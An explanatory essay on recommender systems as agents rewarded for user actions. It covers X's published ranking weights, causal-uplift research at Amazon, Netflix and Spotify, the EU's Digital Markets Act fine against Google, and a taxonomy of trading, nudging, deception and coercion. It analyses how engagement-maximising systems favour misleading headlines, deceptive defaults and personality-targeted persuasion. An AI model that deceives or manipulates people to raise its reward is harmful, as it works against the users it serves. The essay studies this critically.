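# Recommender systems as agents rewarded for what their users do

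## What a recommender system is and in what sense it is an agent

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, posts or products, for a particular user. Video sites use one to fill the home page, shops to suggest the next purchase, and social networks to decide which posts a person sees first. Nobody can look through millions of videos, so the system saves users work by filtering out most of the unpromising ones. The company that runs it usually earns its money from advertising or sales, and judges the system by engagement, meaning the user actions that platforms count, such as clicks, viewing time, likes, shares and purchases.

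*An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) describes the interaction in general terms, treating the software as an agent whose reward depends on its ability to influence what a human user does. "Agent" here means a system that chooses actions by their expected contribution to a goal and updates from the results. The term does not imply consciousness. Many people would still hesitate to use the word for a program that sorts a list, and whether it fits depends on how the program works.

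### From the catalogue to the screen

X, formerly Twitter, has published the code of its default feed, "For You", which makes the feed a convenient example. Its catalogue is the set of recent posts. Scoring every post for every user would take far too long, so a faster step, candidate selection, first narrows the catalogue. The candidates come from two main sources: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts by strangers that a retrieval model finds by comparing a learned numerical profile of the user with similar profiles of posts. According to X (2026), a single transformer (the kind of neural network behind chatbots), adapted from the language model Grok-1, then ranks all the candidates together. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code as it stood in August 2026, reports a few thousand candidates per request, of which 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the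 screen.

To narrow the thousands of candidates to 50, the model estimates how likely the user is to take each of several dozen actions on each candidate, such as liking it, replying to it, copying its link, reporting it, or following or muting its author. It bases these estimates on records of past behaviour, both the user's own and other people's. Collaborative filtering, a common technique, groups users who liked the same items and recommends to each what the others in the group liked, so it can work without any information about what the items contain.

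Ranking turns the predictions into one score per post and sorts the posts by score. X then makes several corrections, which JOPR traces through the code. Posts from strangers keep 75% of their score. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5%, a third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%, so that one account cannot fill the feed. Another step moves similar posts apart. Finally, X displays the posts, keeping the fifteen surplus ones in reserve because safety checks remove a few after ranking.

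Then the system logs what the user does. Recent actions affect which candidates it gathers for the next request, and the accumulated records become training data. X logs only some actions for training. It counts a complaint or a block towards ranking only if the post reached the person through the home feed, so a group whose members open a post from a link in a chat and all report it should not have the same effect.

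The system's policy is the rule that determines, from the records, what appears on the screen. At X, the policy includes every step just described, from candidate selection to the final reordering.

Most of what the system logs is implicit feedback, which is behaviour that it treats as a sign of approval or disapproval even though the user did not mean it as a message. Explicit feedback, such as a star rating, requires asking users, and Burr and colleagues observe that watching them is often cheaper. The standard measure is the click-through rate, the number of clicks on an item divided by the number of times the system showed it. If 1,000 people see a headline and 100 click, the rate is 0.10. A system that learns from this rate has evidence that an item was rewarding enough to click, but no information about why.

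### The formula X publishes

A platform that counts several dozen kinds of action has to decide how much each is worth. X made its decisions public on 13 August 2026, when it added the working weights to its code. The formula itself is short. For a user $u$ and a post $x$,

$$\text{score}(u,x)=\sum_k w_k \, P(\text{action } k \mid u,x),$$

where $P$ is the predicted probability that this user will take action $k$ on seeing the post, and $w_k$ is the weight that X has set for that action. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, listed the August weights for Russian readers. X has changed some of them since, and the later column below follows Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an outside reader's account of the release at the start of December 2026.

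| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 | Weight, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Send by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

Suppose the model gives a user these invented probabilities: 5% for liking a post, 0.4% for replying (weight 5 in August), 0.1% for copying the link and 0.002% for reporting it. With the August weights, the terms are 0.025, 0.020, 0.020 and −0.005, and the score is about 0.06. The like is more than twelve times as probable as the reply but adds only 0.005 more to the score. If the post is an original one and its author and the user follow each other, X raises the reply weight from 5 to 20, and the score doubles to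 0.12.

The weights multiply probabilities for one viewer, and the formula doesn't include the number of likes or reports a post has already collected. Soon after the release, some people wrongly claimed that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. X added a note to the code the next day to correct this. According to the note, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it would have no effect on the ranking without a very large weight. The ratio does apply to one viewer's probabilities, so an extra 0.1 percentage points of report probability lowers a post's score as much as an extra 46.8 points of like probability raises it.

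Outsiders cannot confirm that X's servers run exactly the published code, as several readers objected in the comments under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, and Mick found that the final switch for one new rule was missing from the public version. These weights also go out of date quickly. When Twitter released an earlier formula of this kind in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* remarked that platforms tend to adjust such weights often. In October 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, said that X was developing models that better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

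### The agent in the model of Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman

Burr and colleagues adapted their definition from a standard textbook of artificial intelligence, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. An "intelligent software agent" is any program that one can describe as having a model of its environment, using the model to take actions that serve its goals, and acquiring information with which to update the model. For a recommender, the environment includes the behaviour of a person. The interaction then runs in a cycle:

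1. The system chooses an action from those available, for example which videos to show, in what order and with what pictures.
2. The user chooses in turn. The choice gives away something about the user's knowledge and preferences, and it also settles how much reward the system's action earned.
3. The cycle repeats, and both sides learn from it.

The second step does double duty. One click is both a piece of evidence about the user and the system's pay. (The ways in which a system can affect that click, which the paper sorts into trading, nudging, deception and coercion, are a separate matter.)

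To say how the system chooses, the paper borrows the expected-utility formula of decision theory. Let $s_i$ be the present state of the environment, $a$ an action open to the agent, and $s_1,\dots,s_n$ the states that might follow. Then

$$EU(a,s_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{n} P(s_j \mid a,s_i)\,U(a,s_j),$$

and the agent takes the action for which this sum is largest. $P(s_j \mid a,s_i)$ is the probability that state $s_j$ follows if the agent does $a$, and $U(a,s_j)$ is what that outcome is worth to the agent. The formula keeps beliefs, which sit in $P$, apart from goals, which sit in $U$. The paper uses "utility", "reward" and "value" interchangeably. It is clearer to keep "reward" for the number that the system is built to make large and "user utility" for how good an outcome is for the user, by the user's own standards.

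Online advertising fits the formula closely. When a page loads, the advertising system multiplies what each advertiser will pay for a click by the chance that this visitor will click. An offer of $2.00 with a 1% chance of a click is worth 2 cents on average, so it loses the space to an offer of 50 cents with a 5% chance, which is worth 2.5 cents.

X's score has the same form. The transformer estimates the probabilities, and the company sets the values. Unlike the textbook's outcomes, these can occur together, since one person may both like a post and reply to it, but their expected values still add up. X justifies its largest weights partly by the rarity of the action. That justification does not affect the order of the feed, but it is slightly odd, because in decision theory the probability already accounts for rarity and the utility expresses only how much the outcome matters.

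Burr and colleagues call their model an idealisation. Few real systems list every outcome of every action. Many estimate the expected reward of an action directly, or follow a rule of thumb that happened to work in earlier trials. Burr and colleagues see no reason to expect an effective system to carry out the full calculation.

### Two articles

An invented example shows one consequence of the formula. A news site can put one of two articles at the top of a user's page. The first is useful, and the user clicks on it with probability 0.10 and gets a value of 5 from reading it. The second has a misleading headline, which raises the probability of a click to 0.14, but reading it is worth −1 to the user because it wastes a little time and causes some annoyance. The site's system earns a reward of 1 per click.

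| | Chance of a click | Worth to the user if read | System's expected reward | User's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful article | 0.10 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Misleading article | 0.14 | −1 | 0.14 | −0.14 |

The system shows the misleading article. Over a thousand page views, this gains it 40 clicks and leaves the users together 140 units worse off instead of 500 units better off. The predictions are accurate, and the system maximises what it was specified to maximise. Its calculation doesn't use the third column of the table, so it would make the same choice if the misleading article were worth −100.

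Few large platforms reward clicks alone, and X's negative weights show how much a second signal can change a ranking. The December formula weights a click at 0.274 and a tap on "not interested" at −55.72. The misleading article's lead from clicks is therefore 0.04 × 0.274, or about 0.011. If one in 700 of the people who clicked on it then tapped "not interested", and the model predicted this, the useful article would rank higher. This safeguard works only when readers notice that the headline misled them and tap "not interested", because a reader who never notices leaves the same record as a satisfied one.

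### Predictors, bandits and reinforcement learning

The system in the example already had the two probabilities, but a real one has to learn them. Three common ways of doing this differ in how far ahead the system looks and in whether it experiments.

A click predictor is trained on the log of past displays and what users did, and it outputs the probability of a click. Sorting items by this probability gives a policy that always shows the item with the highest current prediction. However, the log covers only what the system has shown. Suppose the misleading article, with its true rate of 0.14, gets no clicks in its first five showings, which happens nearly half the time ($0.86^5 \approx 0.47$). A system that uses raw averages would estimate the rate as zero and never show the article again.

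A bandit algorithm experiments by showing some items it is uncertain about in order to learn how users respond to them. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds must divide the coins between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. X's published code has an optional mode of this kind, off by default, for posts that few people have seen. For each candidate post, it draws a like rate at random from the plausible values, then promotes the post with the highest draw.

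Bandits of the ordinary sort treat each display as a fresh round whose result has no bearing on the next. Reinforcement learning, in its full form, drops that assumption. The system tries actions and adjusts its policy to obtain more reward over time, allowing for the possibility that what it shows now changes the situation it will face later. To add up rewards that arrive at different times it uses a discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to 1:

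$$r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots$$

With $\gamma=0$ only the next reward counts, and the system is myopic. With $\gamma=0.9$ a reward ten steps later still counts for about 35% of its full value, and the system is long-horizon. The value of $\gamma$ can change which item the system picks. For example, one video might bring a reward of 1 today, after which the user loses interest, while another brings 0.8 today and 0.8 tomorrow. A myopic system picks the first, but a system with $\gamma=0.9$ picks the second, which is worth 0.8 + 0.72 = 1.52. Some platforms have deployed long-horizon systems. X's published ranker is closer to myopic. It predicts a user's reactions to each post, weighs them and sorts the posts accordingly.

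### Is "agent" the right word?

Such a ranker combines a click predictor with a rule that puts the highest scores on top, and the combination selects for clicks. A sceptic can say that it has no goal, but this is correct only about the predictor. Training pushes the predictor towards accurate forecasts, and an accurate forecast that nobody will click on an article counts as much as an accurate forecast that everybody will. In the December release of X's code, for example, Mick found a prediction of whether the viewer will finish a video, with a weight of zero in the formula. The system forecasts this outcome but does not use the forecast to rank videos. If someone at X makes the weight positive, the feed will begin to favour videos that people finish, although the forecasts themselves will be the same as before.

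So the goal lies in the scoring and sorting, and a recommender counts as an agent, though only in a thin sense. The definition requires that a program learn and that it can be described as having a model and goals, and a great many programs would qualify. A predictor that was never updated and took no account of new behaviour would fail on learning, but live recommenders easily meet that requirement. Meeting the definition does not show that a system plans ahead, or that it represents the user as a person whose opinions could be changed. Whether it does either depends on the reward and the horizon.

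Another objection is that the agent is the company rather than the recommender system. The evidence from X supports this up to a point. Between August and December 2026 the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 to −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and finally −55.72, and the ranker did not make those changes to its own goal. Burr and colleagues acknowledge that the designer selects the utility function and keeps it fixed, and that it usually reflects the developer's aims. But no one at the company decides that a particular user should see a particular post at a particular moment, and the people who set the weights may not know which kinds of post will score well under them. Burr and colleagues add that a design process can stumble on a highly effective rule of thumb and exploit it, which may make the system's behaviour hard for humans to interpret. It seems best to keep both descriptions, because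 the question of who should answer for a feed is mainly about the company, while predicting what will appear in it requires looking at the system and its reward.

Some philosophers would go further and call the software a moral agent. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that moral agency does not require a mind. As Burr and colleagues summarize the argument, an agent is anything that, at a suitable level of description, is interactive (it acts on its environment and the environment acts on it), autonomous (it can change its own state) and adaptive (it can change the rules by which it does so). A moral agent is an agent whose actions can cause moral good or evil, and recommenders meet these conditions. Floridi and Sanders confine the conclusion to accountability. People may censure the software by repairing, removing or deleting it, but it is not responsible in the sense of deserving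 reward or punishment. Burr and colleagues have reservations, because perhaps nothing can be a moral agent without being morally responsible, and because many animals would meet the same conditions although people do not normally count them as moral agents. Many philosophers also hold that a moral agent must be a moral patient, a being whose own interests count, and this is much less plausible for current software than for at least some animals. Burr and colleagues take no side on the label, since on either view the software makes decisions that affect people in morally significant ways.

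## Why its reward depends on influencing users, and why it is not neutral

Burr and colleagues hold that a recommender's rewards are conditional on its ability to influence the user, and that such a system is not neutral about what the user chooses. The first of these claims rests on an argument that is easier to judge with its steps written out:

1. The system's reward comes from things that users do, such as clicking, watching or buying.
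2. What users do depends causally on what the system shows them.
3. The system chooses what to show by expected reward.
4. So it favours whichever display moves users towards the actions that earn reward.

The argument doesn't require the system to plan to influence anyone, and the influence may be welcome. When a video site shows someone a documentary she is glad to have found, it has moved her towards an action that earns reward. Still, each premise faces a serious objection, and the premises alone are not enough to establish the conclusion.

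### Rewards that do not come from users

Much of what a recommender does has no obvious connection with user actions. For example, X lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author and applies safety checks regardless of what the viewer thinks of a post. An advertiser who pays per display owes the money even if everyone ignores the ad.

X's rules limit which posts can be shown, but the order of the remaining posts still depends mostly on predicted user actions. Payment per ad display also depends on users, because a site can sell the tenth advertising space in a feed only if someone scrolls that far. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes systems at Netflix whose reward can be the click-through rate or user retention. Retention is a slower measure of success, but it too depends on what users do, because they decide whether to stay subscribed.

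Even with "user action" taken this broadly, the premise isn't true of every system. If a newspaper's editors graded every article and software sorted the home page by grade, nothing a reader did would affect the score. The argument would not apply to that page, although the page might influence its readers a great deal.

### Clicks that would have happened anyway

People mostly arrive at a site already wanting something, and perhaps they would do much the same whatever the site showed them. Someone shopping for winter gloves on Amazon may click on a recommended winter hat, but she might have searched for a hat and reached the same page without the recommendation.

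Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, tried to find out how often this happens. They used browsing records that 2.1 million people had agreed to share, covering nine months of visits to Amazon in 2013 and 2014. They looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped while direct traffic to the products recommended beside them stayed nearly flat. They required flat direct traffic because some events raise interest in both products. When an author appears on television, for example, interest in all of his books may rise, and clicks from one book to another may reflect that interest rather than the recommendation. If direct interest in the other product has not changed, the extra clicks on it are probably due to the recommendation.

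From more than 4,000 such jumps, Sharma and colleagues estimated that about 3% of visitors to a page click on a recommendation because it is there. Clicks on recommendations were about four times as common in normal weeks, so at least 75% of the resulting page visits would probably have happened without the recommendations. Counting every click attributes roughly 30% of all page visits in the data to recommendations, and the same correction reduces this to about 8%. The estimate covers page views, not purchases. It also covers only the list headed "Customers who bought this also bought", which was the same for every user, so it may not apply to a personalised system.

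The objection is therefore right about most of those clicks, but the premise requires only that displays make some difference, and randomised tests show that they do. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2012 test by Belluf and colleagues, in which a Latin American shopping site randomly chose which of 600,000 users would get recommendations for a month. Recommendations raised page views per user by 5–9%.

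Better evidence about a personalised system comes from Netflix. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of choice to what two million American users watched from about 7,000 titles. They estimate that replacing Netflix's recommendations with random ones would cut engagement by 16%, and that recommending the most popular titles to everyone would cut it by 12%. Five of the six authors worked at Netflix, and these figures come from simulations. However, the model's predictions agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.86) with a randomised test in which Netflix made some categories of title more prominent and others less. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports a direct experiment at the company, in which better recommendations raised both engagement and the share of viewing that began from a recommendation.

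The 16% figure also indicates how much viewing would continue if the recommendations were bad. Users could still search, and they would still see the row of titles they had half-watched.

### Predicting an action and causing it

Another complaint is that a ranker like X's only makes predictions and doesn't calculate how much showing a post will change what the viewer does.

This is correct, but it doesn't refute the third premise, because X sorts the posts by those predictions. Companies also select more slowly, by testing two versions of a system on different users and keeping the one with better results. Burr and colleagues mention that Google once chose among 41 shades of blue for its links this way.

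The complaint weakens the conclusion more, because a reward can depend on an action without being a reward for causing it. If every guest gives a hotel doorman a coin, his income depends on what guests do, but he did nothing to bring them to the hotel. A recommender may be in a similar position, depending on which actions count towards its reward.

### Milk and headphones

Suppose an online shop can show a user only one item. She buys milk nearly every week, so she will buy it with probability 0.90 if the shop shows it and 0.88 if it doesn't. She will buy headphones with probability 0.20 if the shop shows them and 0.05 if it doesn't. The recommender gets a reward of 1 for each purchase, and showing one item does not affect whether she buys the other.

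| The shop shows | Chance she buys milk | Chance she buys headphones | Reward, if only the displayed item counts | Reward, if all purchases count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Headphones | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.08 |

A system credited only for sales of the item it shows will pick milk, because she buys an average of 0.90 per visit when it is shown, compared with 0.20 for headphones. If the system is credited for everything she buys, it will pick headphones, because she then buys 1.08 items on average, compared with 0.95 when it shows milk. Over a thousand such visits, the milk display would be credited with 900 sales but would have caused only 20 of them, while the headphones display would be credited with 200 and would have caused 150.

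A little algebra shows why the wider credit favours headphones. Let $p_i$ be the chance that she buys item $i$ if the shop shows it, and $q_i$ the chance if it does not. If the shop shows item $i$, the expected number of purchases is

$$\sum_j q_j + (p_i - q_i).$$

The sum covers what she would buy with nothing on display. Here it is 0.93 whichever item the shop picks, so the choice depends only on the difference $p_i-q_i$. This difference is the causal effect of the display, often called its uplift. The uplift is 0.02 for milk and 0.15 for headphones.

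*Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023), a survey of the field, has a similar example. A user has a 95% chance of buying bottled water if it is recommended and a 90% chance if it isn't. For an energy drink, the chances are 50% and 20%. Most traditional recommenders would recommend the water.

The shop that counts only the displayed item meets all three premises, yet it favours the display that influences the user less. The conclusion therefore needs a further condition. It would be enough for the reward to cover all the relevant actions, however they come about, or for the action to be impossible without the display. *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (2020) gives advertisements as an example of the second case. Nobody can click on an advertisement that never appeared, so $q$ is zero and the causal effect of the display equals the full probability of a click.

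Feeds mostly resemble advertisements in this respect. A user would rarely see a stranger's post unless the feed showed it to her, so predicting whether she will like it amounts to predicting the effect of showing it. A close friend's post is different, because she might have looked for it herself. A like on one post may also replace a like on another, in which case the feed causes particular likes without increasing the total.

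The claim by Burr and colleagues is therefore accurate for advertising and for most of what a feed shows. It is too strong for a shop that credits its recommender with every sale of an item the recommender displayed, because the reward then depends on the user's action but only slightly on the system's influence.

Netflix falls somewhere between the two. Zielnicki and colleagues compared the chance that a user watches a title after Netflix recommends it to her with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. They attribute 51.3% of the gap to selection, meaning that the users who get the recommendation were likelier to watch anyway. Mere exposure, the effect that the recommendation would have on anybody, accounts for only 6.8%, although it triples an average user's low chance of watching. The remaining 41.9% comes from targeting, because the users who get the recommendation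 respond to it more strongly than the average user would. So about half of the gap is prediction and about half is influence. With Netflix's older method from ten years earlier, targeting and exposure would have mattered almost equally, so the newer system is much better at finding the people whom a recommendation will influence.

### Who gets the credit for a sale

A platform needs a rule for deciding which clicks and sales to credit to its recommender. Spotify credits a recommendation if the user plays the music within minutes or hours of seeing it. Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models*, explain that a model trained on this kind of credit can waste recommendations. A fan who checks a band's new releases every week is very likely to play the new album after a recommendation, so a model that maximises the probability of a play will favour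 recommending it to her. The recommendation makes no difference to whether she plays it, and it uses space that could have gone to something else.

To learn what users would do without a recommendation, a company has to withhold it from some of them at random. Spotify was already doing this routinely, but the two groups were hard to compare. For users who got no recommendation, the company counted plays over two days, since people take longer to find music by themselves. Suppose a fan plays an album with probability 0.30 within an hour of a recommendation, and 0.40 within two days without one. Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.10, as if the recommendation had made her less likely to play the album.

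Vlontzos and colleagues therefore avoided subtraction. Their system recommends an item only if the user is likely to play it with the recommendation and unlikely to play it without one. In a two-week test on millions of users, this rule cut the number of displayed recommendations by 7.1%. Listening to recommended content fell by 0.37%, which could be due to chance.

The test doesn't show that the other 93% of recommendations led people to content they would not otherwise have discovered, though Spotify's engineers infer this. The engineers set the thresholds with a target reduction in mind, so the 7% partly reflects how much they decided to cut. A stricter rule might have found more recommendations that made no difference.

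Other companies are making similar changes. *From Prediction to Incrementality* (2026) reports that LinkedIn built a system that chooses marketing messages for its feed by their estimated causal effect. In a live test, the system raised the main measure of success by 7.2%, though the evidence is not very strong (p = 0.041). At Netflix, Guo and colleagues estimate how much engagement the company would lose if the recommender had to replace an item with the next-best alternative. A title that many people watch can score low on this measure if there is a close substitute. In 11 experiments in which Netflix had removed whole rows from the home page, their estimates for rows accounted for about 82% of the variation in lost engagement.

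The choice of measure also matters in ordinary product testing. A test that compares total sales with and without a recommender measures the recommender's causal effect. *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* points out that comparing the click rates of two recommenders' items does not measure this effect, because users might have clicked on those items anyway. If a company keeps whichever version has the highest total sales, it is selecting for influence on users, even if the ranker inside each version only predicts.

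A platform that credits its recommender only for causal effects wastes less space and measures more accurately what the recommender achieves. But it also rewards the recommender for finding people whose behaviour it can change, an incentive that is missing when the recommender gets credit for milk that users would have bought anyway. And uplift doesn't measure whether the change was good for the user, because headphones that she regrets buying count the same as headphones that she enjoys.

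### What it would mean to be neutral

A recommender is neutral, in the sense that matters for this argument, if its reward is the same whichever available option the user chooses. Strictly speaking, a recommender that works by maximising reward cannot be neutral. If every choice earned the same reward, including the choice to leave, every display would have the same value under the expected-utility formula, and the system would have no basis for showing one item before another. Calling a recommender non-neutral in this sense is not an accusation, because any reward that can guide its choices makes it non-neutral.

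People who ask for a neutral feed usually want something weaker than neutrality about what users choose to do. They may want neutrality towards items, which means that the same action earns the same reward whichever item it concerns. X's published formula comes fairly close to this, since its weights are mostly the same whoever wrote the post, apart from adjustments for strangers and mutual followers. But the formula is very far from neutral about what users choose to do, because it favours likes and penalises reports.

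They may instead mean that the display is neutral, with no option given a better position, a larger picture or a box ticked in advance. Whether a display is neutral in this sense doesn't depend on what the company rewards. For example, an online shop could list its products in random order and still care very much whether anyone buys one.

Neutrality towards items protects users less than one might expect. The news site in the earlier example was neutral in this sense but still put the misleading article at the top of the page.

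### Every order favours something

No long list can be presented in a completely neutral way, because some items must come first and most of a large catalogue will not fit on the screen. Guo and colleagues note that content in higher positions gets more attention regardless of its quality. Burr and colleagues make the same point using an idea from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Nudge*, that anyone who offers people a choice has to arrange the options somehow, and the arrangement will affect what they choose. Burr and colleagues infer that a recommender unavoidably steers users towards its own goals, but that goes too far. An alphabetical list of restaurants helps those that begin with A, but nobody chose that order for what it would earn. Some influence is unavoidable, but a company decides whether to build a system that selects its displays for their effect on reward.

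The usual example of a neutral feed is a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. But this order also favours some posts over others. If one account posts twenty times a day and a friend posts once a week, the account gets 140 places in the feed for each one the friend gets. Posts made just before the user opens the app appear first, whatever they contain, and anyone who wants more attention can get it by posting more. The user's reactions do not affect the order, but the company may still have chosen it because it expected people to stay longer, in which case the choice was not neutral.

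Random order would be fair to every item in the long run, but it would be little help to someone choosing from 7,000 titles. The estimated 16% loss of engagement at Netflix gives some idea of how much the company would lose. It is harder to say how much users would lose, and Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about it.

### A coach, a search engine and a feed

Users can want a system to be partial. Burr and colleagues describe a fitness tracker that follows someone's activity and picks a good moment in the evening to remind her of the bedtime she has committed to. A tracker that favored sleep no more than another hour of television would be useless to her. Its partiality is benign because she set the goal and can change it, and because the tracker is judged by whether she goes to bed. If the company judged it by how often she opened the app, a reminder that led her to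 spend half an hour studying sleep charts would count as a success.

A search engine is also partial, but in a way that suits most of its users. Burr and colleagues treat it as an exception among recommenders because users who find the right link and leave indicate that the results were good, while staying indicates the opposite. They observe that social networks do not seem to aim for short visits. If a user opens a page, taps the top item after five seconds and does not come back for an hour, a search engine and a feed would record the same behavior. That behavior would count as success for the search engine, but the feed may have lost an hour of viewing.

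The engine's reward is imperfect evidence that it helped, because people who give up also leave. But the reward doesn't favor longer visits, and a satisfied user has no need to continue. This is an advantage over a feed, where each success tends to lead to more use.

### Bids, margins and a company's own products

The contrast is weaker than it seems, because search engines sell advertisements too. In the kind of advertising auction described earlier, two equally likely clicks can differ greatly in value depending on which advertiser is paying, so the system is no longer neutral between items.

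Profit margins have the same effect. Suppose a user would buy a plain pair of headphones with probability 0.20 and a branded pair with probability 0.15, and the shop makes $5 on the plain pair and $12 on the branded one. The expected profit is $1.00 for the plain pair and $1.80 for the branded one, so the shop shows her the pair she is less likely to buy. Burr and colleagues give the example of a video site choosing between a free video and a paid one, while also calculating the expected advertising revenue from each. They add that such conflicts of interest are typical of offline trade too. A shopkeeper can put the profitable brand at eye level, but cannot rearrange the shelf for each customer as a recommender system can.

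A platform may also sell products that compete with the items it ranks. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts the largest platforms, forbids them to rank their own services more favourably than similar ones from third parties. The European Commission's press release *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (23 July 2026) reports that €460 million of the total was for favouring Google's own services in search results. The rest concerned its app store. The Commission found that Google put its services at the top of the results page, or gave them richer visuals and filters, while similar services from other companies did not have the same prominence.

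The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) names services for comparing products, flights, trains and lodging, as well as Google Maps, translation, sports results and games. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the test that the Commission applied. A service meets the test if it is distinct from search and appears with the search results, other companies offer similar services that also appear there, and Google treats its own more favourably. One of the services is a solitaire game, which Google's own programmers wrote and which users can play in the results when they search for "play solitaire". They do not need to go anywhere else, so for that query, at least, Google's search engine does not succeed by sending the user away.

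One objection, quoted in Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026), is that the ruling amounts to "product degradation" on behalf of a few complainants. In September, Washenko (2026) reported in *Google will 'degrade' Search in Europe to avoid EU fines* that Google would go ahead with such changes. The objection has some force, because a box with flights and prices may well be more convenient than a list of links. But by that reasoning, an equally good box from another company should get the same prominence, and the Commission found that rivals did not get it. By the time of the fine, Google had proposed changes and begun testing them, and the Commission called some of them substantial progress. Google had the right to appeal.

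The rule that Google broke requires neutrality towards items only with respect to who owns them. Google may still legally prefer results that people click on. The case also differs from the milk and headphones because the partiality was in the design of the results page, including the boxes, pictures and filters that Google gave to its own services. The Commission objected to that design and did not need to show that any system had learned from users' behaviour to favour those services.

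## Trading, nudging, deception and coercion

A recommender rewarded per click gets the same reward for a headline that misleads the user as for an article she is glad to find. To distinguish these cases, Burr and colleagues also apply their model of a decision to the user, who has a set of available actions, beliefs about what each would lead to, and a value for each result. The kinds of influence differ in which part of her decision they affect.

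| Kind of influence | What it acts on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | The actions open to the user | A news site shows an article only to users who agree to share their data |
| Deception | Her estimate of what an action will bring | A video's title promises an interview that the video does not contain |
| Trading | The options on offer, so that both sides gain | A video site finds her a documentary she enjoys and earns money from its advertisements |
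| Nudging | The biases and mental shortcuts with which she decides | A shop mentions that three of her friends bought the headphones |

Burr and colleagues use "persuasion" to cover both trading and nudging, meaning any influence without deception or coercion. Trading requires some knowledge of what the user wants. A hotel site may ask her whether she cares more about location or price, while a price comparison site may assume she wants the cheapest offer. The system models her values but does not adopt them, and her benefit is a means to its reward.

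The paper's definition of nudging comes from Thaler and Sunstein. A nudge changes people's behaviour in a predictable way without forbidding any option or significantly changing the economic incentives, and people can avoid it with little effort or expense. It works because people rarely weigh every option. They tend to stay with the option already selected on a form, notice what comes first and copy others. A nudge can leave people better or worse off.

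### Hard cases

Burr and colleagues count an advertisement that the user cannot skip as a mild form of coercion, because the site has removed the option of going straight to what she came for. By that standard every price would be coercive, since a shop also requires customers to pay before they take headphones home. Whether something is a threat or an offer usually depends on what one compares it with. Suppose a video is worth 5 to a viewer and sitting through the advertisement reduces that by 1. She is 4 better off than if she left, but 1 worse off than if the site let her skip. This looks more like a trade if she can easily leave, and comes closer to coercion if leaving is hard. Burr and colleagues mention a German antitrust case that raised the question of whether Facebook's users were free to reject its terms on personal data, or whether fear of social isolation forced them to accept.

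In this taxonomy, a headline deceives a user if the article doesn't match what the headline led her to expect. If the article does match and she regrets the click anyway, the headline nudged her. "Surgeon left clamp inside patient for eleven years" is a nudge if the article reports exactly that, because it attracts clicks through morbid curiosity without misleading anyone. "What this surgeon did next stunned the hospital" can be literally true and still deceive, for example if the user expects a scandal and the article is about a generous donation.

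Autoplay starts the next video unless the user stops it. It counts as a nudge as long as she can see the button that stops it. If the setting is four menus deep, autoplay is no longer easy to avoid and begins to resemble coercion. Burr and colleagues observe that autoplay removes the need to make a decision. It therefore fits poorly into their model, in which the user's choices reveal something about her preferences. Autoplay is a convenience, and arguably part of a good trade, for someone playing music while she cooks, but it relies on inertia to keep someone watching when she meant to go to bed. The site records viewing time in both cases.

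A personalised discount changes the payoff, so it is trading, not nudging. Suppose headphones cost a shop \$30 and normally sell for \$50. A student who would pay at most \$45 gets a private offer of \$40, and both sides gain from a sale that would not otherwise have happened. Another customer would pay up to \$60. The shop shows her a list price of \$64 with "your 10% discount", so she pays \$57.60. She gains \$2.40 and the shop gains \$27.60, so the sale meets the definition of trading, although she would have gained \$10 at the normal price. If nobody ever pays \$64, the discount is also deceptive.

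Defaults are a standard example of nudging. Burr and colleagues mention Amazon, which favours the Kindle edition of a book over the paperback. But defaults can also affect beliefs, because some users treat them as advice. If a user assumes that the shop has preselected the edition most readers prefer, when it has preselected the one with the highest margin, the default misleads her even though the shop has said nothing false. A user who keeps the default through inertia, without wondering why it was preselected, has not been misled.

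The same display can be a trade for one person, a nudge for another and a deception for a third, so nobody can classify it just by looking at the screen. The taxonomy is still useful for identifying what went wrong in a particular case.

### Advertisements matched to personality

Some nudges adapt to the individual. Burr and colleagues give the example of advertisements tailored to personality, and describe one set of experiments as clear evidence that software agents could use this technique to control people's behaviour to a significant degree. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reported three field experiments, reaching more than 3.5 million people, in which advertisements matched to personality brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases.

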